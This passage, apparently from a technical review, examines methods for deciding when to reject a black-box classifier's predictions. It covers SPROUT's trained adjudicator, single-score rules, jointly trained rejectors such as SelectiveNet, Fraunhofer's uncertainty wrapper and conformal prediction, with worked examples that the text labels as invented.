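The three network records from the previous section show why the choice of adjudicator matters. The classifier confidently labelled all three as normal (UM2 = 0.03), but only A was. The checker flagged B, the familiar attack (UM5 = −0.79), and only UM1 flagged C, the new attack (UM1 = 0.80).

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the wrapper's designers have 10,000 past predictions, all as confident as these three, and know which were wrong. They group the predictions by whether UM5 is negative and whether UM1 is above 0.5.

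| Checker | UM1 | Predictions | Wrong | Share wrong | Similar record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Up to 0.5 | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | A |
| Agrees | Above 0.5 | 500 | 60 | 12% | C |
| Disagrees | Up to 0.5 | 400 | 240 | 60% | B |
| Disagrees | Above 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 80% | |

The simplest adjudicator is a threshold on one measure, such as "reject if UM2 exceeds 0.25". This rule accepts all three records, including both attacks, and all 470 errors in the table.

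A stricter rule is to reject a prediction if any measure crosses its threshold, here UM2 above 0.25, UM5 below 0 or UM1 above 0.5. This rule passes A and rejects B and C, which is the ideal result for these three records. But it also rejects all 500 predictions that resemble C, of which 440 were right. Adding measures makes the rule reject more correct predictions. If each of eleven measures independently crosses its threshold for 5% of correct predictions, the rule rejects 43% of correct predictions. Real measures tend to flag the same predictions, so the figure would be lower, but it can't be lower than 5%.

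Requiring two measures to cross their thresholds reduces the false alarms. In this example it also lets both attacks through, because B and C each have only one suspicious value.

A trained adjudicator uses the shares in the table. With c = 0.25, it passes A (1%) and C (12%) and rejects B (60%). It misses the attack in record C because most of the unusual records in the past were harmless. With c = 0.1, it rejects C as well.

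| Adjudicator | Rejected | Errors passed | Cost if c = 0.25 | Cost if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UM2 alone | 0 | 470 | 470 | 470 |
| Any measure | 1,000 | 90 | 340 | 190 |
| At least two measures | 100 | 390 | 415 | 400 |
| Trained, c = 0.25 | 500 | 150 | 275 | 200 |
| Trained, c = 0.1 | 1,000 | 90 | 340 | 190 |

When rejecting a prediction does little harm, the "any measure" rule does exactly as well as the trained adjudicator. It needs no examples of wrong predictions beyond any that designers need to set the thresholds, and an engineer can check it by reading it. The trained adjudicator does better when a suspicious value in one measure is stronger evidence of a wrong prediction than a suspicious value in another. Its results here look better than they should, because they come from the same 10,000 predictions that supplied the shares.

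### Stacking

Training one model on the outputs of others is called stacking, or stacked generalization, and dates from 1992. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 2011) describes the usual form, in which several level-0 models each predict the class of an input and a level-1 model uses their predictions to choose the final class. In SPROUT, the uncertainty measures are at level 0 and the adjudicator is at level 1. The adjudicator predicts whether the classifier's label is wrong, rather than choosing a class as the usual level-1 model does.

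The level-1 model has to learn from data that the level-0 models have not seen. *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection* (2011) warns that reusing the same data leads to overfitting, where the model fits its training data well but new data badly. In SPROUT, for example, a fully grown decision tree labels almost all its own training data correctly, and so does a powerful checker. Those data would therefore contain hardly any errors for the level-1 model to learn from, and the checkers would agree with the classifier far more often than they do on new inputs.

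Ting and Witten avoid this by dividing the data into ten parts. They train the level-0 models on nine parts, record their outputs on the tenth, and repeat this until they have outputs for all ten parts. SPROUT makes a single split, which is quicker but yields outputs for only some of the data.

Ting and Witten also found that the level-1 model did better with class probabilities than with labels alone. With probabilities and a simple linear model at level 1, stacking beat the best single model on nine of ten datasets and matched it on the tenth. With a decision tree at level 1, it did worse than the best single model on seven of the ten. SPROUT uses many trees at level 1. The tree did beat the best single model on the largest dataset, which had 20,000 rows, so the result is evidence against using trees on small samples more than against trees in general. It suggests that a company with a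 few thousand labelled predictions should try a linear adjudicator first.

### How the Florence group trained the adjudicator in 2023

Zoppi and colleagues started with 33 public datasets. Eleven were about network intrusion, ten about attempts to fool biometric sensors such as fingerprint readers, and seven about hardware failure. Three came from networked devices and machinery, and the other two were the image collections MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used eight kinds of classifier, from logistic regression and single decision trees to two neural networks designed for tabular data.

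The training works as follows:

1. Split each dataset into a part for training and a part to hold back.
2. Train each of the eight classifiers on the training part, and fit the measures on the same part. Fitting includes training the checkers and the autoencoder.
3. Run each classifier on the part held back, and compute the eleven measure values for every prediction.
4. Compare each predicted label with the correct one, and mark the row as right or wrong.
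5. Pool the rows from many classifiers and datasets into one table.
6. Train a classifier on that table to predict the right-or-wrong mark from the measure values.

Running eight classifiers on each of 33 datasets produced 264 files of rows. The group trained the adjudicator on the pooled files from 29 datasets, which had more than 13 million rows. They tested it on the 1.8 million rows from the other four datasets (SDN20, UNSW-NB15, MNIST and Fingerprint).

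The group held back rows within each dataset so that the measures would behave as they do on new inputs. It also held back four whole datasets to imitate a user who applies the finished adjudicator to an unfamiliar task.

For step 6, the group compared XGBoost with a random forest and chose a forest of 30 trees because it detected misclassifications more accurately. Each tree in a random forest is trained on a different random sample of the rows. It divides them by a series of thresholds, such as "UM7 below 0.2" and then "UM2 above 0.4", into groups of mostly right or mostly wrong predictions. Because later thresholds can depend on earlier ones, a tree can learn that a high UM1 matters only when the checkers disagree. The forest averages the estimates of its 30 trees. Zoppi and colleagues do not state which data they used to choose between the forest and XGBoost. If they used the four test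 datasets, the test results are too favourable, but the effect should be small because there were only two candidates.

Pooling also gives large datasets more influence. The network dataset ISCX12 has 600,000 data points, while a hand-gesture dataset has 1,474. Neither paper mentions reweighting the rows, and without it ISCX12 counts about 400 times as much. Training then minimizes the adjudicator's average error over rows, but a user with a new task would want it to do well on the average dataset.

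### Three kinds of adjudicator in 2026

Khokhar and colleagues trained separate adjudicators for supervised classifiers of tabular data, unsupervised classifiers and image classifiers. Each kind of classifier uses a different set of uncertainty measures, so their rows cannot be pooled.

| | Tables, with labels | Tables, without labels | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Datasets for training | 26 | 7 | 3 |
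| Datasets held out | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Pooled rows | More than 13 million | About 2 million | About 0.26 million |
| Chosen adjudicator | Random forest, 30 trees | Random forest, 50 trees | XGBoost, 100 stumps |

The 2023 test depended on a single choice of four datasets. In 2026 the group repeated the training for tabular data five times, holding out a different selection of datasets each time, and reported the average and spread of the results. For images, it held out each of the four datasets in turn.

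The rotation makes the results less dependent on a lucky choice, but five selections of five datasets can cover at most 25 of the 31 labelled tabular datasets. In the one selection that the paper lists, the held-out datasets include the company BackBlaze's hard disk records from 2020, and the training pool includes a dataset that merges the company's records from 2017 to 2020. The four yearly datasets have 132,161 data points in total and the merged one has 132,155, so the merged dataset almost certainly contains the 2020 records. The adjudicator would then have already learned from predictions on disks that were supposed to be new to it.

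The count of 13 million rows for tables with labels is also puzzling. Khokhar and colleagues report holding back 30% of each dataset. All 31 datasets together have about 4.19 million data points, so nine classifiers would produce about 11.3 million rows, and fewer with only 26 datasets. They may have held back a larger share, or the 13 million figure may be left over from 2023.

The group chose each adjudicator by training several kinds of classifier on the pooled rows and comparing how well they detected errors. Khokhar explains in a doctoral thesis at the University of Florence that each row also contains the black-box classifier's label and class probabilities, but that the adjudicator uses only the values of the uncertainty measures. The probabilities would be hard to use because their number varies with the number of classes.

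A stump is a tree with a single threshold on a single measure. XGBoost adds up the outputs of its trees, so with 100 true stumps the total is a sum of separate contributions, one for each measure. Such an adjudicator can learn that a high UM9 is suspicious, but not that it is suspicious only when the other networks disagree. It is therefore less flexible than a forest, which may help when the rows come from only three image datasets.

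### Using SPROUT on a new task

The library contains ready-made adjudicators, so a user with a new classifier does not have to repeat any of this. Khokhar and colleagues give a short program that applies one of these adjudicators to a new labelled table.

The user first splits the labelled data in half. The program sends one half to SPROUT, along with the name of the adjudicator to load. SPROUT fits the measures from scratch on that half. It computes the usual range of each feature and trains the checkers, the bagged decision trees and the autoencoder. It loads the adjudicator from a file and leaves it unchanged. In the example, the user then trains a random forest on the same half as the classifier to protect. An existing classifier would also work if it has the label and probability functions that Zoppi and Bargiotti specify.

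The loaded adjudicator works only with the measures it was trained on. If a user replaces the UM5 checker with a weaker one, UM5 still lies between −1 and +1, but −0.5 is no longer the same evidence of an error. A user who drops UM8 because it is slow needs an adjudicator trained without it.

Once the wrapper is running, an input such as record B goes through these steps:

1. The classifier returns the label "normal" and its three class probabilities.
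2. SPROUT computes the eleven measure values. UM8 and the UM6 group of tree-based checkers take the most computation.
3. The adjudicator receives the eleven values and returns its decision. For record B, whose checker disagrees with high confidence, it would probably reject.

In the group's experiments, the wrapper made classification take about four times as long for labeled tabular data, and about five times as long for images and for classifiers that learn without labels.

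Before relying on the wrapper, the user should test it on the other half of the labelled data. The last lines of the published program are meant to do this, but they contain mistakes. They compute the rejection rate as a percentage and then subtract it from 1 as if it were a fraction, and they use the true class where they should use whether the prediction was correct. The user should instead compare the classifier's labels with the correct ones and count the four outcomes directly.

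### What a yes or no leaves out

If c is fixed, the adjudicator only needs to return a yes or no. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-class task with c = 0.2. The best rule accepts a label if its probability exceeds 0.8, so it treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same.

A yes-or-no adjudicator has a value of c built in. A standard random forest returns the more likely of its two answers, so it rejects a prediction when the estimated probability of error is above 0.5. This is the best rule if an error is twice as bad as a rejection. Khokhar and colleagues mention no other cut-off. If an error is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the cut-off should be 0.05, and the forest wrongly accepts every prediction with a risk between 0.05 and 0.5, such as record C, which has a risk of 12%.

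An adjudicator that returns the estimated risk leaves the cut-off to the user. With the invented table of 10,000 predictions, the choices are:

| Reject if risk exceeds | Rejected | Errors passed | Error rate among passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 470 | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 390 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 150 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 90 | 1.0% |

A designer who must keep the error rate among passed predictions below 2% with as few rejections as possible would choose a cut-off of 0.5. One who can tolerate rejecting a tenth of all inputs would choose 0.1. Franc and colleagues prove that both goals, like Chow's cost-based goal, lead to a cut-off on the probability of error, so the same score works for all three. The cut-off can also change during operation without retraining, so a car might use a lower one on a motorway than in a car park. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled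 Components* describes a monitor whose designers choose the cut-off by plotting the error rate against the share of inputs that receive a decision.

A score can also be used to estimate the residual error without any correct labels. If the estimated risks are accurate, the expected number of errors among the passed predictions is the sum of their risks, which cannot be calculated from yes-or-no outputs alone. With the cut-off at 0.5, the sum is 9,000 × 1% + 500 × 12% = 150. Chow noted the same connection for the ideal classifier, whose error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects at each threshold.

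SPROUT's estimated risks may well be inaccurate on a new task, because they reflect how common errors were among the pooled predictions. Suppose 10% of those predictions were wrong, and certain measure values were nine times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. The adjudicator would put the risk at 50%. If the new classifier is wrong only 1% of the time, the same measure values would mean a risk of about 8%. The ranking of predictions from safest to riskiest can still be correct, and Franc and colleagues show that a correct ranking is enough, provided the user sets the cut-off with labelled data from the new task.

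SPROUT users can probably recover such a score. The function that returns the yes-or-no decisions also returns the measure values and the adjudicator itself, and a random forest can normally output its averaged estimate. With 30 trees, the estimate may be coarse. If every tree is fully grown, each outputs 0 or 1, so the lowest nonzero risk estimate is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. Such a forest could not distinguish a prediction with a 1% risk from one with a 2% risk, which matters when an error is 70 times as bad as a rejection.

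## Three other ways to decide when to reject

SPROUT computes up to eleven values for each prediction and passes them to an adjudicator trained on millions of other predictions. Some researchers think this is unnecessarily complex and prefer a threshold on a single score. Others would train the classifier and the rejection rule together. A group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) wants a wrapper to give each prediction an error probability with statistical backing.

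### One score is enough

A classifier already returns its class probabilities, so a score based on them takes almost no extra time and needs no second model. The user sets one threshold, which an inspector can read and test. A forest of 30 trees trained on other people's datasets is much harder to check.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) add in *DOCTOR* that a well-trained classifier makes few errors, so its owner is unlikely to have enough examples to train a good error detector. SPROUT makes up for the shortage by using errors from other tasks, but this works only if the uncertainty measures take similar values on those errors and on the classifier's own.

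The usual single score is the highest class probability, which is 1 − UM2. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this score can rank predictions well even when it is misleading as a probability. Their network for MNIST's handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 86% to its wrong answers and 91% to random noise. Softmax partly explains these high values because it exponentiates the raw scores, so with two classes, a difference of 3 between the raw scores becomes a probability of 95%.

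Right answers mostly had even higher probabilities. In a random pair of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one had the higher probability 97% of the time on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). This ranking is good enough for a threshold set on labelled data, but it does not guarantee high rejection precision. On MNIST, only 1.7% of predictions were wrong, and rejection precision averaged about 48% across thresholds.

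*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls the highest probability the canonical baseline for predicting failures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that more elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones like it.

#### Using all the probabilities

DOCTOR's main score uses every class probability:

s = 1 − Σ p_i²

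This is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities would differ. The wrapper rejects a prediction if s / (1 − s) exceeds a threshold γ. The score can separate predictions that have the same highest probability:

| Class probabilities | UM2 | DOCTOR's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.535 |
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.596 |

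With γ = 1, the wrapper passes the prediction in the top row and rejects the other two.

Granese and colleagues justify the score with two bounds on the chance of error. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the true chance lies between 1 − √(Σ p_i²) and 1 − Σ p_i². For the middle row, the bounds are 0.32 and 0.54, and the true chance is 0.45. The bounds widen as the classifier's probabilities move away from the true ones, so a confident error can still have a low score.

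DOCTOR also includes a rule based only on the highest probability, which Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* is equivalent to the baseline. With two classes, the squared score also ranks predictions in the same order as the baseline. Granese and colleagues nevertheless report that it ranks them slightly better on two-class film reviews, at 84.4% compared with 83.7%. The difference must come from how they calculated the figures.

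DOCTOR needs no training data, but someone still has to choose γ. Granese and colleagues call this the most important obstacle, because choosing it well takes labelled examples that may be too expensive to collect.

#### Repairing a bad ranking

Some very accurate classifiers are bad at ranking their predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, at least 5% of the passed predictions were wrong no matter how many the threshold rejected, and the error rate rose at very high thresholds.

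Cattelan and Silva's repair leaves the network unchanged and rescales its logits, the raw scores z_k that go into the softmax. It subtracts their mean μ, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

s = max_k (z_k − μ) / (Σ_j |z_j − μ|^q)^(1/q)

A high value indicates confidence. The exponent q is the only setting, and the user picks the q that ranks errors best on labelled examples. The method also works on a black box that returns only probabilities, because the logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant, and subtracting the mean removes that constant.

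Here are two invented predictions with five classes, scored with q = 4:

| Class probabilities | Highest probability | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| 0.64, 0.34, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.861 |

The highest probability ranks the bottom prediction as safer, even though its second most likely class is close behind at 0.34. The rescaled score ranks the top prediction as safer because none of its other classes stands out. The rescaled score helps if the classifier tends to give unlikely classes too much probability.

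Cattelan and Silva found that this kind of underconfidence caused the bad rankings more than overconfidence did. They suspect the cause is training methods that soften the labels, for instance by labelling a picture as 90% cat. After the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL could pass 55% of the images with a 2% error rate among the passed predictions. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose q almost optimally.

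The repair, or one of its close relatives, helped 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, no alternative improved noticeably on the highest probability, so the user can keep it. After the repair, the networks' performance with rejection depended almost entirely on their accuracy. People who favour a single score can therefore argue for improving the classifier rather than the wrapper. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a reason to expect this link with accuracy. When a model estimates the true class probabilities more closely, its highest probability also tends to rank its errors better.

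The repair doesn't help when there are only two classes. Subtracting the mean makes the two logits equal in size and opposite in sign, so s is the same for every prediction. With two classes, any score that treats the classes alike and rises with the highest probability ranks predictions in the same order. If that ranking is bad, improving it requires either treating the two classes differently or using information from outside the classifier's output, such as the output of SPROUT's checkers.

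#### The Dirichlet wrapper

A single score can also come from a small additional model. Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2019), in *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability*, consider a company that rents a classifier over the internet and applies it to a new kind of text. For example, a classifier trained on restaurant reviews might have to label film reviews as positive or negative. The company cannot see the training data and does not know how far to trust the classifier's probabilities.

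The wrapper treats the returned probabilities y as the centre of a range of plausible ones. It describes the range with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The distribution's parameters are

α = βy

where β sets how tightly the lists cluster around y. If y is (0.25, 0.25, 0.50), the third probability typically varies by about 0.20 in either direction when β is 5, and by 0.11 when β is 20. A small neural network reads the same text as the classifier and outputs β. The wrapper then draws many lists from the distribution, averages them, and uses the entropy of the average as its score.

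The network for β has to learn from labelled examples of the new task, so this wrapper loses the advantage of needing no extra training. The training sets in the experiments ranged from about 14,500 to 186,000 reviews. The wrapper still decides whether to reject by comparing one score with one threshold.

Mena and colleagues tested four pairs of review collections, training a classifier on one and applying it to the other. Rejecting the 10% of reviews with the highest scores raised accuracy on the remaining predictions by 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points. When a classifier trained on Yelp reviews labelled film reviews, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 82.4%, which implies a rejection precision of about 71%.

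Mena and colleagues report that this beats the entropy of the original probabilities, but the published formula does not explain why. The mean of the Dirichlet distribution is y for every β. As the number of draws grows, their average therefore approaches y, and its entropy approaches the entropy the company could have computed without the wrapper. The reported advantage presumably comes from using a limited number of draws, or from code that differs from the formula. A score based on the spread of the draws would depend on β even with many draws, but the only such score they tried, the share of draws whose top class differs from the most common one, did badly.

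*Uncertainty-based Rejection Wrappers for Black-box Classifiers* (Mena, Pujol Vila and Vitrià i Marca, 2020) describes a later version that also covers classifiers that return only a label. It is meant to detect confident errors and protect against unfamiliar inputs, which is close to SPROUT's purpose.

### Rejection should be trained in

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) uses an exam as an analogy to argue for joint training. The exam has ten questions, one per course topic, of which students must answer only five. A student who knows this in advance can study the five easiest topics thoroughly, while one who doesn't spreads the same effort over all ten. A classifier that learns to label every input, even though it will be allowed to reject some, is like the student who studies all ten topics.

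An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two classifiers each label 1,000 inputs, with a penalty of 1 for each error that isn't rejected and c = 0.25 for each rejection.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 150 | 200 |
| Where they occur | Evenly over all inputs | All in one recognisable group of 250 |
| Penalty without rejection | 150 | 200 |
| Lowest penalty with rejection | 150 | 62.5 |

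A is more accurate, so a developer who ignores rejection would choose it. But with A, every input has a 15% chance of error, which is too low to justify a rejection. B is worse than A without rejection but much better with a rule that rejects the group of 250.

#### Choosing a classifier and a rejector as a pair

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, train a predictor h and a rejector r together to minimize the average loss. The pair passes the prediction for an input x if r(x) is above 0 and rejects it otherwise. The loss is 1, c or 0, as in the cost-based rule for a fixed classifier, but here the classifier can change too.

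Cortes and colleagues also show that a threshold on confidence can fail when the predictor is simple. Suppose a sensor gives readings from 0 to 10. Readings from 2 to 6 always mean "normal" and readings above 6 always mean "fault". Below 2, the sensor is unreliable and the two are equally common. The best predictor with a single dividing line puts it at 6 and treats distance from the line as confidence. Its prediction for a reading of 1 is then among its most confident, but is wrong half the time. A confidence threshold first rejects readings near 6, which the predictor always gets right. A separate rejector can reject everything below 2 instead.

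With 1,000 evenly spread readings and c = 0.25, the predictor alone has a penalty of 100. The separate rejector reduces this to 50, while no confidence threshold reduces it. This example is a strong objection to relying on one score, but a weaker objection to SPROUT, because a rule trained after the predictor could also learn that low readings are unreliable. Joint training is necessary only in cases like that of classifiers A and B.

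The loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0, c and 1. A small change to h or r usually leaves it the same, so a training algorithm cannot tell which direction is better. Cortes and colleagues replace it with a loss that changes gradually:

max( 1 + (r − yh)/2, c(1 − r/(1 − 2c)), 0 )

Here y is +1 or −1 for the two classes, and the sign of h gives the predicted class. The first term grows when the pair passes a wrong prediction, and the second grows when it rejects. With c = 0.25, the best pair has r = 0.5 and h = ±2.5 where it passes predictions, so the new loss is 0 for a right prediction and 2.5 for a wrong one. Where it rejects, it has r = −0.75 and h = 0, and the loss is 0.625. These losses are 2.5 times the original penalties of 0, 1 and 0.25.

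Cortes and colleagues prove that minimising the new loss leads to the same decisions as minimising the original one, as long as h and r can take any form. Their method handles two classes and requires c to be below 0.5. The algorithm in Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri's *Boosting with Abstention* builds its decision in rounds, adding a simple predictor and a simple rejector as a pair in each round.

#### SelectiveNet

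Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet applies joint training to neural networks with any number of classes. The user sets a target coverage t, the share of predictions the network should pass, instead of a penalty for rejection. The network has a shared body and three outputs, called heads. One head predicts the class. Another gives a selection value g between 0 and 1, and the network passes the prediction if g is above 0.5. The third, an auxiliary head, also predicts the class but is used only during training.

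The training loss is

½ [ selective loss + 32 · max(0, t − coverage)² ] + ½ · auxiliary loss

The selective loss is the average of the training examples' prediction losses, weighted by g. Reducing g for a difficult example therefore reduces both its influence on the classifier and its chance of being accepted.

Without the coverage term, the network could reach a very low loss by passing only a few easy examples. If the target coverage is 80% and the network passes 70% of examples, the term adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 to the selective loss. The auxiliary loss counts all examples equally. Geifman and El-Yaniv found this loss essential because a network that focuses on some examples too early tends to choose the wrong ones and never learns good general features.

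Coverage on new data can still miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to pass 75% of images passed 80%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by adjusting the cut-off for g, using images that don't need labels. With 5,000 such images, coverage will be within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence. Measuring how many of the passed predictions are wrong still requires labels.

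Each SelectiveNet network is trained for one coverage level. An operator who wants to pass 95% of inputs on one route and 70% on another would ideally train two networks, whereas with a score they would only have to set two thresholds.

Joint training also doesn't necessarily produce the best rejector. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) discusses a hybrid that trains a network as SelectiveNet does, then discards the selection head and rejects inputs whose highest class probability is low. The hybrid slightly outperforms both of the methods it combines, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from what the classifier learns. SYNC is a new training loss designed to make the selection head worth keeping.

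### A wrapper should state an error probability it can defend

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how a threshold on the highest class probability can guarantee a limit on the error rate. But the limit applies to the average across all predictions that pass the threshold, so a road-sign classifier that meets a 1% limit overall may be wrong far more often in heavy rain.

Fraunhofer IESE's uncertainty wrapper estimates the chance of error in the current situation. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced it and distinguished three sources of uncertainty:

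- Model fit concerns how often the classifier is wrong in general, even under good conditions.
- Input quality concerns conditions that make a particular input harder, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
- Scope compliance concerns whether the classifier is working in the setting its developers intended.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) illustrates the wrapper with a traffic sign classifier for use in Germany. The classifier reports a 50 km/h limit with a confidence of 0.9999, but the wrapper does not use this confidence to estimate the chance of error. On a dry day in Germany, the wrapper's upper bound on the chance of error is 0.3%. In rain of about 7 mm per hour, the bound is 2.1%. If the satellite position is in New York, the bound is 100%, because the test results from Germany provide no evidence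 about errors there.

The wrapper can use information that the classifier never receives, such as rain sensor readings or GPS coordinates, whereas SPROUT's measures all depend on the classifier's input or on models that process it. But the wrapper requires someone to identify the relevant factors and find a way to measure them, and a factor they miss cannot affect its estimate. SPROUT can be set up without this domain knowledge.

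To build a wrapper, the designers:

1. List the factors that may affect errors and decide how to measure each one.
2. Run the classifier on labelled examples and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
3. Train a decision tree to divide the examples by these factors into groups with different error rates.
4. Run new examples, representative of the intended use, through the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf (a final group).
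5. Give each leaf an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.
6. Build a separate check for inputs outside the intended scope.

Step 4 needs new examples because the error rates on the old ones would be too low. The upper bound in step 5 guards against a leaf that has few errors only by luck. A domain expert can also check the tree for implausible results, such as rain appearing to make signs easier to recognise.

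For each prediction, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and combines that leaf's bound with the result of the scope check. Suppose the leaf's bound is u and the chance of being out of scope is at most v. If every out-of-scope prediction counts as wrong, the chance of error is at most v + (1 − v)u, which is about 1.3% when u = 0.3% and v = 1%. The surrounding system can reject the prediction if this figure exceeds its limit.

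#### How many error-free cases a bound requires

Suppose a wrapper passes n test predictions and all of them are right. If the true error rate among passed predictions were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 error-free cases, the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. Supporting an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases, or about 47,000 cases if one prediction is wrong. At 99% confidence, it takes about 46,000 error-free cases, because ln 100 is about 4.6.

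These numbers count only passed predictions. A wrapper that rejects 12% of inputs needs about 34,000 labelled inputs to obtain 30,000 passed ones. If nothing passes, there is no evidence about the error rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of rejection around an image classifier that stays fixed after training, treats the error rate in this case as undefined rather than zero.

The same arithmetic applies to SPROUT. A user whose test data include 4,400 passed predictions without an error can claim only that the error rate is below about 0.07%, even if the adjudicator learned from millions of rows.

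For the uncertainty wrapper, the 30,000 cases have to fall in a single leaf. If that leaf receives 5% of all inputs, the wrapper needs 600,000 examples in total. Dividing the data more finely makes the estimates more specific but supports each one with fewer cases. With 20 leaves and 99% confidence in each leaf's bound, there is up to a 20% chance that at least one bound is too low.

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell from the light each cell gives off under a laser. The factors included the brightness of each marker dye and the share of similar cells with the same predicted type. They had an unusually large amount of calibration data, about 2.3 million measurements, and chose a confidence level of 99%. They removed leaves with fewer than 200 measurements in one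 wrapper and fewer than 50 in the others. At that confidence level, the lowest possible bound on the error rate, for a leaf with no errors, is 2.3% with 200 measurements and 8.8% with 50.

The 2.3 million measurements came from only 33 blood donors. The 3/n formula assumes independent cases, but cells from the same donor or the same laboratory run have much in common. If the network handles the blood of one donor in a hundred badly, a sample of 33 donors has a 72% chance of including no such donor, no matter how many cells each gives. The bounds are therefore better supported for new cells from similar donors than for new patients.

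#### Sudden jumps and repeated images

A small change in conditions can cause a large change in a decision tree's estimate of the error probability. Gerber and colleagues show a tree for a pedestrian detector in which the estimate is 6% up to a distance of 11.45 metres and 21% just beyond. With a limit of 10%, the wrapper would pass a prediction at 11.4 metres and reject one at 11.5. Both figures can be correct averages for their groups, but the true risk surely rises gradually.

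They tried forests and trees that let an input belong partly to several leaves, so that it might get half its estimate from one leaf and a quarter from each of two others. All the alternatives smoothed the jumps, and random forests gave the most promising estimates overall. But they took more computation and were harder to read, because an expert has to follow many paths instead of one.

A moving car captures many images of the same sign. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, combine the labels from successive images into one and estimate the chance that the combined label is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels five images of a sign as 50, 50, 80, 50 and 50, and the wrapper's error estimates are 10%, 10%, 30%, 10% and 5%. A majority vote gives a combined label of 50.

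Multiplying the five estimates gives an error probability of 0.0015%. This is valid only if the errors are independent, but dirt on the lens affects every image. Using the lowest estimate, 5%, tends to select one that is too optimistic. Using the highest, 30%, leaves out the agreement among the images.

Groß and colleagues instead give the tree four additional factors for the series so far:

| Factor | Value in the example |
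|---|---|
| Share of labels that match the combined label | 4 out of 5 |
| Number of images | 5 |
| Number of different labels | 2 |
| Sum of (1 − error estimate) over the matching images | 3.65 |

The tree learns from past series how often the combined label was wrong for different values of these factors, so it doesn't assume that the images are independent. Its bounds still require many separate series. The study used 392 original series for calibration and created 28 versions of each with different simulated weather and lighting, but these versions show the same signs as the originals.

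#### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction also provides a statistical guarantee for a black-box classifier, but it returns a set of classes, which contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

In a common version, the user runs the classifier on labelled calibration examples and records the probability it gives to each example's correct class. Suppose this probability is at least 0.08 for 95% of the examples. The set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.08, apart from a small correction to this threshold for sample size. If the traffic classifier returns 0.55 for normal, 0.40 for flooding and 0.05 for port scan, the set is {normal, flooding}. If it returns 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the set is {normal}.

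A natural rejection rule is to pass the label only when the set contains exactly one class. With the 95% guarantee, at most 5% of all inputs can lead to a passed error, so the rule limits the residual error, ε_w, to 5%. But the guarantee does not carry over to the passed labels alone. If 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right class and 600 have a single class, all 50 misses could be among those 600, and 8.3% of the passed labels would be wrong.

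The sets are correct 95% of the time on average over all inputs, but may be correct less often in rain and more often in sunshine. The uncertainty wrapper's bound applies to one label in one kind of situation. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods and found that the wrapper gave more reliable error probabilities for single labels, the task it was designed for. A combination of both methods produced the sets that adapted best to different situations. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) uses a conformal method directly to accept or reject a malware classifier's labels.

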